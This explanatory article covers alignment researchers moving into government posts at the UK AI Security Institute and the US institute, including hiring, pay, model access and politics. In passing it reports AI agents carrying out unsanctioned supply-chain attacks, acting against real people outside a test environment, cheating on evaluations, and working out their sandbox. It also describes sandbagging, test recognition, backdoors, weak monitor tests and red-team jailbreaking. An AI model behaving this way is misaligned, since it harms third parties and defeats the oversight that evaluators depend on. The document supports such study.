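# Technical AI alignment researchers in government and policy posts

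## Which posts researchers take, and why governments want them

Technical AI alignment researchers study how to make advanced AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Since 2023, some have taken government jobs at the AI institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States, in legislators' offices, and at regulators. Some still run experiments, while others have stopped and instead explain the technology to ministers, draft bills, or check whether companies obey a law. People say both groups have "moved into policy", even though their work differs considerably.

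### What these researchers know how to do

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. One problem in the field is test recognition. Developers test a model before release to learn how it will behave afterwards. If the model can tell a test from real use, and behaves better in the test, the results mislead everyone who relies on them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists this problem among the research areas of the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers can study it by giving a model the same task twice, once with signs that it is a test and once without, and measuring whether it behaves differently.

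A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute runs these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. One test of ability is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. Testing what a model tends to do requires giving it the chance to do something nobody asked for. In September 2026 the institute reported on simulations that did this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through the software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This kind of evaluation overlaps with alignment research, because an unsanctioned attack is a clear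 case of a system departing from its users' intentions.

### Why a government would want the skills in-house

The company that trains a frontier model decides which tests to run on it, how much effort to put into them, and what to publish. A government without its own evaluators can read the company's report and ask questions about it, but has few ways to tell good answers from bad ones. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies should not "mark their own homework". AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI with cars. A US federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets standards, while AI companies share details of their models with the US government under a voluntary arrangement.

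Companies' test results are hard to interpret, so a government that has them may still know less about a model than it thinks. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report adds that even developers often find it hard to predict how a model will acquire new abilities.

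Tests can also contain flaws that only a practitioner would look for. In November 2026 the UK institute published a case study on monitors, the systems that watch an AI agent for harmful actions. To show that a monitor is reliable, testers have a model attempt attacks and count how many the monitor catches. The case study found that the choice of attack strategy can make the result misleading. If the attacks are easy to catch, the monitor scores well even if it would miss harder ones. An official who had never built such a test would probably not know to ask which attacks the testers chose.

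Relying on outside auditors reduces the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs some to judge the auditors. The Great American AI Act, a bill that two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would make frontier developers retain independent auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The draft would also have the US institute license those auditors, so somebody in government would still have to tell a competent one from an incompetent one.

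Governments want alignment researchers for economic reasons as well as to protect the public. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the British government, when it set up the fund for alignment research in 2025, argued that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and choosing sensibly between proposals of that size takes people who know the field.

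Governments that employ these researchers still depend on the companies. According to The New York Times, the UK institute has no regulatory power and its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. They can check claims that can be settled by testing the finished model, but must take the developer's word for the rest. Some governments also get less access than others. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Other governments had to rely on Anthropic's account or on the UK institute's findings, which came out six days after the announcement.

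The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. Yet the UK institute keeps much of its research private, and AP reported in November 2026 that the US institute had stopped publishing its research. When findings stay secret, officials may be better informed, but the public has to trust an agency instead of a company.

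### Research posts and advisory posts

It is most useful to divide these government jobs by their main duty. Researchers in research posts mainly run experiments or evaluations, while those in advisory posts mainly use their technical knowledge to explain, draft, negotiate or enforce.

The work of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which simulates attacks on AI systems, shows roughly what a week in a research post involves. The New York Times watched four members try to get a chatbot to reveal information it should withhold. They first asked in various ways. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it stopped refusing. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, so a week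 can include an attack, a report and the start of the next attempt. Researchers presumably spend some of the remaining time on writing and briefings, since the institute's tasks include informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments.

Researchers in advisory posts spend their weeks reading, attending meetings and writing memos rather than running experiments. Someone advising on the Great American AI Act, for example, would have to read a 269-page draft and consider what auditors should judge. A law recently passed in Illinois has auditors judge only whether a company follows its own safety framework. The draft would also have them judge whether the company is doing enough about catastrophic risks. A former evaluator is well placed to advise on this choice because it depends on whether anyone can yet measure what counts as enough.

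Advisers also get drawn into work far from AI safety. Jade Leung was the British prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), her minister credits her with securing an AI deal between the UK and Ukraine and with establishing "AI Growth Zones". Such work may be valuable to a government, but an alignment researcher would have to learn a new field to do it.

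No agency seems to publish a breakdown of its staff's hours, but a reasonable guess is that a research post leaves more than half the week for experiments, while an advisory post leaves almost no time for them outside evenings and weekends. The difference can be smaller among senior staff, because the head of a research team may spend as much time in meetings as any adviser.

Even a research post may not involve work on alignment. Of the seven research areas the UK institute gives as examples, alignment and control (how to oversee AI systems that may be somewhat misaligned) are the clearest fit for an alignment researcher. Autonomy, which includes models' ability to evade human control, comes close. Work on cyber misuse or on how AI could sway people's views uses many of the same experimental skills to study different questions.

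A former alignment researcher may take either kind of post, but a research post changes their work much less than a policy post does. Geoffrey Irving describes a move of the first kind in *Reflections on AISI*. He left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the UK institute, started in April 2024, and two years later announced that he would leave to found a nonprofit alignment research organisation. His occupation hardly changed with either move. A colleague who left DeepMind for a legislator's office would have changed occupation as well as employer. Some people do both kinds of work at once. Leung, whose background is in AI governance rather than alignment research, was chief technology officer of the UK institute while she advised the prime minister. A person's daily work is therefore a better guide to the kind of post they hold than their job title.

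### Where the posts are

Most researchers who take these posts go to one of four places. The UK institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before and after their release. By its own account it has more than 100 technical staff, most of whom probably hold research posts.

The US institute, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026, is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It also offers research posts, but its position in government is unsettled. Its officials have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

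Legislatures bring in technical people mostly through legislative fellowships, which place an outside expert in a legislator's or committee's office for a fixed term. These posts are purely advisory, and a third party usually pays for them.

Regulators and state agencies apply existing laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Much of the work is reading what companies disclose and judging whether it satisfies the law, so most of these posts are advisory as well.

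### Two questions, and the size of the field

A researcher who stops running experiments after taking a government post may lose the ability to run them, or may keep it while the field moves on to other methods. This matters as much to the agency, which hired her for what she knew, as it does to the researcher who hopes to go back.

A researcher who joins a government improves its ability to understand AI systems and to make, apply and enforce decisions about them. She may also reduce the total amount of competent alignment research, unless she continues it in her new post or someone equally good takes over her old one. How much a single departure matters depends on how many researchers there are.

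There are few technical AI safety researchers. The latest count of the whole field, from September 2025, was about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, mainly governance, policy and advocacy. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. No complete count for 2026 appears to exist.

The analyst searched for organisations that work on AI safety, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people at each. His count therefore misses people who work on AI safety outside recognisable AI safety organisations, particularly in universities. Readers soon found errors in both directions. One academic centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 he had estimated, while a member of a Cambridge institute thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25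 people counted as its governance staff belonged in that category. The count also left out most Chinese institutes. He estimated that the UK institute had 50 technical staff, half the number it now claims, although growth since 2025 may explain some of the difference. "Technical AI safety" is also a broader category than alignment research, since it includes security and tests for misuse.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, gives a newer but partial figure from March 2026. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Although the count included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called it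 too low, but declined to give their own figures. xAI did not reply. For Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people, against 40 technical staff in the 2025 count. Different definitions must account for much of the gap, but probably nobody knows the size of the field to within a factor of two.

This uncertainty also affects any estimate of what the field loses to government hiring. If 50 technical researchers left for advisory posts, the field would lose about 8% of its technical people by the 2025 count, or about 4% if the true total is twice as large. According to the same count, technical staff were growing by about 21% a year, so the field would replace 50 people in about five months. Most of the newcomers would be junior, however, and AI safety organisations have the most difficulty hiring experienced researchers who can supervise others.

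## Taking a research post at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute is the obvious place to apply for an alignment researcher who wants to keep running experiments while working in government. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced AI models. It recruits from almost any country and has published enough research for applicants to judge the work in advance. However, much of the appeal of its posts depends on companies and a government outside Britain.

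### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in the summer of 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which recruited well-known people first. According to its progress reports, the Taskforce spent its first 11 weeks recruiting professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October it had added leaders from OpenAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and had tripled the capacity of its research team.

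In November 2023 Sunak announced the institute at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the Taskforce became the new body. By early February 2024 it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 more researchers, and had begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, partly to attract more candidates.

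Since then the technical staff has roughly tripled, to more than 100. But in May 2026 the New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100, including people from the intelligence agencies. The two counts probably differ in whom they include.

The institute's funding has grown too. The AI Security Institute's *About* gives a budget of £66 million a financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year. According to Mint's column, the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last just over three and a half years at the current rate of spending. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million without stating a period. If the government spreads this over three years, the annual budget will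 rise by about 60%.

The senior recruits gave the institute credibility with the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer in 2024.

Leung's second full-time job, as the prime minister's adviser on AI, helped the research staff because someone who knew their results in detail was advising the head of government. But the prime minister could hardly get an independent opinion of the institute's work from its own chief technology officer. And when she gave up both jobs in September 2026, for personal reasons, the institute lost its chief technology officer and this link to the prime minister at the same time. According to the Cabinet Office, she became the institute's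 vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser in due course.

Other leaders changed in the same year. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. Irving has left. In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in a research director's post. Anyone who applies because of a particular leader should check that the leader is still there.

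### How the institute hires

One AI Security Institute advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offered posts on the Model Transparency team and closed on 7 June 2026. The team studies whether tests and monitoring of AI systems will stay reliable as models get better at recognising tests or hiding their reasoning.

The team wanted research scientists and research engineers, and was happy to take someone in between. Research scientists design experiments, analyse the results and write them up. Research engineers build the software that lets the team run many experiments quickly. Applicants for either role needed a record of good public work, such as papers, blog posts or other contributions. The requirements did not include a degree. Scientists also needed hands-on experience of research with large language models, the ability to write their own experimental code, and what the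 institute calls "good research taste", the ability to pick problems that matter and drop ones that lead nowhere. Engineers needed to write production-quality code and to have worked with language models at scale.

Every applicant had to be able to supervise AI agents as they carried out tasks and check the quality of their work, which would have looked strange in 2023. Someone who had spent two years away from research might find this the hardest of the requirements to demonstrate.

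Candidates go through some or all of six stages:

1. A review of the CV and application.
2. A screening call.
3. A technical assessment.
4. A research interview.
5. A behavioural interview.
6. A final interview with senior leaders.

The AI Security Institute's *Careers* adds that technical applicants submit a short written statement with their CV, and that the assessment can be a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Applicants may use AI to help with the application, but the examples in it must be true and come from their own experience.

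The advertisement gave no contract length, a serious omission for anyone who plans to return to a university or a company. Applicants should ask about it at the screening call. The institute also takes people on secondment, working there temporarily while another organisation still employs them. For a researcher with a good job to go back to, a secondment may be safer, although the benefits can differ.

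The institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and can sponsor their visas, whereas non-technical staff have to meet the ordinary civil service rules. Security clearance is a bigger obstacle for foreign researchers. Everyone must pass a criminal record check and a basic check of identity and background before starting. The Model Transparency team also strongly preferred candidates who could pass a Counter Terrorist Check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A researcher who has always lived in California could therefore be eligible for the job and a visa, but at a disadvantage against an equally good candidate in London.

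A few posts are effectively closed to foreigners. For a research post on chemical and biological risks, the institute required Developed Vetting, which usually requires at least ten years of UK residence. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of the job advertisement for the post, describes the clearance as largely restricted to UK nationals.

### What it pays

The institute pays its technical staff more than normal civil service rates by adding a technical allowance to the ordinary salary. Staff receive the allowance in their monthly pay and can spend it as they like. The table gives the pay scale from the June 2026 advertisement. The pension column shows the institute's 28.97% contribution, worked out here in pounds.

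| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £37,150 | £27,850–37,850 | about £10,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–50,805 | about £12,800 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–56,960 | about £16,800 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–63,475 | about £20,700 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 | about £20,700 |

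The institute expected to fill the Model Transparency posts at Level 4, with Level 5 for exceptional candidates, so a typical successful applicant would earn about £90,000. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary, which is about 14% of the whole salary.

The institute pays much less than the leading AI companies. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and that many had turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. If the smallest such package was worth $2 million, the people who turned one down gave up at least nine-tenths of what they could have earned. Probably only a minority of researchers ever get such an offer. A newcomer at Level 4 would be turning down a smaller offer, but she would also earn well under £145,000, so these figures are of little use in making her own choice.

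The maximum pay does not seem to be rising either. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), a job advertisement from August of that year, offered between £105,000 and £145,000, and the top of the scale was the same ten months later.

A recruit may lose more money by giving up shares than by taking a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. A researcher coming from a company may hold shares in a business she would be testing, and should find out before accepting the post whether she would have to sell them.

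### What the work consists of

Researchers at the institute can study things that most academics cannot. The Model Transparency team has access to several companies' models before release, and to their reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. One project in the advertisement was to compare, across several companies' models, how well an overseer could detect bad behaviour by reading those traces. A university group could do a version of this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it could not easily compare the most capable models.

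Other projects on the list need no special access. Staff might train an open-weight model in a way known to produce bad behaviour and study how that behaviour arises. They might also use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for misalignment that does not show in its behaviour. All of this would be familiar to an alignment researcher from a company or a good university group.

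Reviewing companies' claims is the part of the job that differs most from academic research. A company may argue that a model is safe to release in a safety case, a structured document that links that conclusion to evidence. Team members read these documents, look for weak steps and give their own view before the company decides. Besides briefing officials, staff have worked with the government's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*. In July 2026 they described how they had tested the monitors that AI companies use on their own systems.

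The blog also gives a fair idea of how much the institute publishes. Its 2026 posts cover whether models would sabotage AI safety research, how much test results depend on the computing power testers allow, and how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on tests of hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In another July post, staff reported that models had cheated in all of the institute's evaluations of cyber capability. The institute has also released several of its tools, including Inspect, a widely used framework for testing language models. A researcher who needs a public record for her next job can build one there, although some of her work will probably stay private.

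Only two of the eight openings in October 2026 were clearly about alignment: one to lead work on the risks of AI agents and one on a red team that tests models for misalignment. The rest included posts on chemical and biological risks, human influence and general engineering. Four of the eight were invitations to express interest rather than defined jobs, so there were fewer posts a person could start than listings.

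### A published study from start to finish

The institute's study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, is a good test of whether its research meets outsiders' standards. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and several universities, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. People commonly feared that larger models would be far more persuasive than small ones, and that chatbots would tailor their arguments to what they learned about each person.

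The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement on an issue, discussed the issue with a chatbot trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, they could separate the effects of model size, extra persuasion training, the chatbot's instructions, and personal information about the participant.

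Extra training made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. The chatbots' size and their use of personal information mattered less. The most persuasive chatbots succeeded mainly by packing the conversation with information. The team checked 466,769 claims the chatbots made and found that the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate.

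This is strong work by the usual academic criteria. The sample is very large, the comparisons are randomised, and the paper passed peer review at a leading journal. Its main weakness, which most survey experiments share, is that the participants had agreed to sit through a conversation about politics, and voters in general may not. The result also mattered to a government because it suggested that rules aimed only at the largest models, or only at personal data, would miss much of the problem.

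Not everything the institute produces is this thorough. Some of its blog posts describe early results or tools, and outsiders cannot judge its private work. The persuasion study is not alignment research, but a paper from the same month on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, comes closer. Staff compared ten detection methods in a game where one side prepared the models and the other tried to find the sandbagging ones.

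### Access depends on other people's permission

Pre-release access to models is perhaps the best professional reason to join the institute, but the institute has no right to it and relies on voluntary agreements with companies. This arrangement seemed to work well until the late summer of 2026. For example, the institute had early access to Mythos.

Anthropic then did not provide the next version, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* soon helped explain why when it reported, citing Politico, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.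 A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, although the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

De Zoete answered in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, but said that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that its relationships with the companies let it test the models that mark "industry-wide capability jumps". This is reasonable, because testing one model from each generation may reveal most of what a government needs to know, but it depends on the companies and the US government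 continuing to let the institute have that model.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes his warning that a country which relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode ended well for the institute, at least for now, but it showed that a foreign government could interrupt the work with a request to two companies.

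How much this should worry an applicant depends on the team. Someone who tests new models' hacking abilities before release would lose much of her work if companies stopped giving access, while someone who studies how misalignment arises in open-weight models could continue almost unchanged. An applicant choosing between teams could ask each one how many of its projects in the past year needed a company's permission.

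### The change of name in 2025

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Alignment researchers had reason to wonder what would happen to their subject, because "security" suggests hackers and terrorists, while much alignment research concerns systems that misbehave without being attacked.

The institute gave a partial answer in March 2025, when its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed among the security risks it would work on that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems. The research director's advertisement that August was narrower in tone and referred to risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. Someone who read only that advertisement might have concluded that the institute was phasing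 out alignment work.

The institute's later actions are better evidence than either text. It advertised for specialists in misalignment in June 2026, was recruiting for its alignment team in October, and runs a grant programme for outside alignment research. Alignment work continued after the change, probably because a government can easily describe the loss of control over an AI system as a threat to national security. Researchers interested in fairness or discrimination had much more to lose. The institute is still part of a government department, so ministers could change its remit again, and an alignment researcher would have little say in the decision.

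### Security takes up research time

In 2026 the institute had a serious accident. During a routine cyber evaluation, its staff found that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action outside the test environment, against real people and organisations. A later investigation examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

One earlier warning came in April, when the institute's engineers placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. The experiment was a sensible precaution, but it showed how hard it is to keep a capable agent from learning about its surroundings.

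After the accident, the institute published an incident report, then an account on 1 October of the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and then the investigation into the model's behaviour. This is more open than one might expect of a body that works with the intelligence services. It is unclear how much research time the changes have taken up. Stricter isolation normally makes experiments slower to set up, and people who test dangerous abilities can expect to spend part of their week on containment. Alignment researchers may mind this less than others, since containing an untrustworthy agent is close to their own subject.

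Vetting also slows work down because teams that need people with high clearance have fewer candidates to choose from, and new recruits may be unable to join some projects until they have lived in the UK long enough. The institute reduces these delays by requiring high clearance only for certain posts.

### Finding and keeping people

The New York Times describes recruitment as a challenge for the institute, and judging by its budget, the institute seems to have more trouble finding people than money. If it paid 100 technical staff the maximum salary of £145,000, plus the pension contribution, it would spend about £16.6 million a year before payroll taxes, a quarter of its budget. Computing, grants and other staff must take up much of the rest. The institute could still probably afford many more researchers at current rates, but it cannot easily pay any of them much more. The £120 million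 announced in October will therefore help recruitment less than the sum suggests unless the government also raises the maximum salary.

Some of the new competition will come from the government itself. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Treasury is also paying £100 million for a laboratory that applies AI to biological threats. Both will presumably want the same skilled people the institute already struggles to hire.

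The institute clearly risks losing staff to employers that pay more, but its best-known departures are poor evidence of this, because Irving left to found a nonprofit and Leung stepped back for personal reasons. Junior staff may be more likely to leave for money, especially those with mortgages or families, but the institute does not appear to publish how many people leave or where they go.

Turnover would be high even if nobody left for money, because some of the staff regard their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". If the average researcher stayed for three years, the institute would have to replace about 33 of its 100 technical staff every year. It has grown by about 35 a year since May 2024, so it would need to hire about 70 a year to keep growing at that pace. To attract researchers, the institute offers early access to several companies' models, freedom from commercial pressure,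 and a direct route to ministers, which well-paid company jobs do not always provide. These advantages seem to have been enough to recruit its first 100 technical staff.

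## Taking a research post at the US institute

The US institute tests many of the same models as the UK institute and has an office in San Francisco, near several of the companies that make them. Maximum pay for researchers is roughly the same at both, but the US institute has far less money and less control over its own affairs. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing reports on the models it tests. Applicants therefore have good reason to look into the politics around the institute as carefully as the work.

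### What the institute recruits for

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency inside the Commerce Department. In December 2025 the institute invited AI experts to register their interest through a short form. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists three ways to work with it: a federal job, a guest researcher arrangement, or a collaboration through a nonprofit. The institute wanted software engineers, AI research engineers, AI research scientists, and specialists in cyber security, biology and measurement. They would work in downtown San Francisco or in Washington, D.C.

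The invitation gave no salaries, contract lengths or closing date, so an applicant learns much less from it than from the UK institute's advertisements. It did describe the work in some detail. Staff would attack AI agents by hand and with automated tools, test models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and write reports on how American and foreign models compare. They would also check the tests themselves, for example by measuring how reliably a language model marks another model's answers.

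None of this work is called alignment research, although some of it is closely related. One project examined whether testers can detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. The methods for finding backdoors overlap with those for finding concealed misalignment. The institute's research blog has also covered models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents, a familiar subject in alignment research.

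The US institute's official mission is narrower than the UK institute's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its national security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The mission includes searching for covert, malicious behaviour in the systems of America's adversaries, but there is no mention of developers anywhere losing control of their own systems. An alignment researcher could use most of her skills there, but she would probably have to present her work as security or measurement.

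### Hiring rules, pay and shares

Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, so many foreign researchers whom the UK institute could sponsor for a visa cannot join the US institute's staff. A guest researcher arrangement, which lets them work at NIST without becoming federal employees, may suit them better.

Agencies normally advertise a job and rank the applicants under fixed rules, which is slow. In December 2023 the government's personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the ranking. Universities and some nonprofits can also lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for up to two years at first. This is probably the safest route for an academic, because she keeps her old job. Companies cannot use the act, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic would normally have to resign.

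Most federal salaries are capped at slightly under $200,000, even in San Francisco. The UK institute's maximum salary is worth about the same but buys more in most of Britain. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted an organisation able to recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty", and said this would take resources.

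His remark makes sense for a researcher who wants two years of public service. It is less helpful to one who wants a career in government, because a larger budget would let the institute hire more people but would not raise their maximum pay.

A researcher's shares can matter more than the salary. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that affects their own or a spouse's financial interests. Without a waiver, a researcher with OpenAI shares could not take part in an evaluation likely to affect the shares' value. If she has to sell, she can apply for a certificate that lets her postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. She must get the certificate before she sells, so anyone with a large holding should talk to the department's ethics lawyers early.

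Under another federal rule, for a year after leaving a company, an official usually needs permission to work on a specific matter involving it if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. A former Anthropic researcher might spend half of a two-year post unable to test Anthropic's models, which are the ones she knows best.

New federal employees also serve a probationary period, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily. It usually lasts one or two years and can last longer for some scientists. In April 2025 President Trump ordered that probationers lose their jobs at the end of the period unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. A researcher on a short tour might spend the whole tour on probation.

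### Paul Christiano and the first staff

Paul Christiano became the US institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched the project that became METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

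His duties at the institute were to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that concern national security, and to help write guidance on such tests and on reducing the risks. It was formally a research post, though a senior one.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his links with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and they complained that the department had rushed the hire through. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and often prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI.

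Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, in effect answered the objections a month later, when she announced Christiano's appointment and said that the institute needed the country's top talent. The objectors seem to have worried more about his associations and the hiring process than about his competence. No resignations over the matter appear to have become public, and he was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, after the presidency had changed parties.

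The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) credits her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident about the institute's future, but the new administration had not yet announced plans for it.

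### The layoffs of 2025 and the first renaming

Two weeks after Kelly left, it looked as though the institute might lose most of its staff. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees across NIST, which Axios had reported might "gut" the institute. The institute was especially exposed because it had existed for only 15 months, so almost anyone it had hired from outside government could still have been on probation.

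Fortune (2025) quoted Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, as saying that the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Frazier added that AI experts who had thought of working for the administration might now reconsider. He thought the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up American AI overrated NIST's power, because NIST mostly carries out policies set by others.

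NIST dismissed several dozen probationary employees in March 2025, many of them from its semiconductor programme, rather than the 497 people had feared. Federal judges ordered several agencies, including the Commerce Department, to take dismissed probationary employees back, but higher courts suspended those orders in April. The institute survived and was recruiting again by the end of the year. Still, for several weeks its researchers had good reason to think they would lose their jobs for being new, however good their work was.

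In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

After it was renamed, the institute continued to test frontier models under voluntary agreements. The government's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including research on AI security and national security evaluations. It also gained some overtly political duties, such as measuring political bias in foreign models and guarding against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation. A researcher who studied models' dangerous abilities could have carried on much as before.

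### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose an alignment researcher, Collin Burns, to direct the institute. Burns had worked at OpenAI, and his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024.

His best-known work concerns how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can yet test this directly, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and 11 colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the more capable system. The weak model labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the team trained the strong model on those labels. They then compared the strong model's accuracy with that of the weak model, and with that of the same strong model trained on correct labels.

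The strong model usually did better than its supervisor, which it could not have done by only copying it. Presumably it already had some grasp of the task, and the labels were enough to bring this out. The team improved the result further by rewarding the strong model for keeping its own confident answers, even when the labels contradicted them. With this change, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

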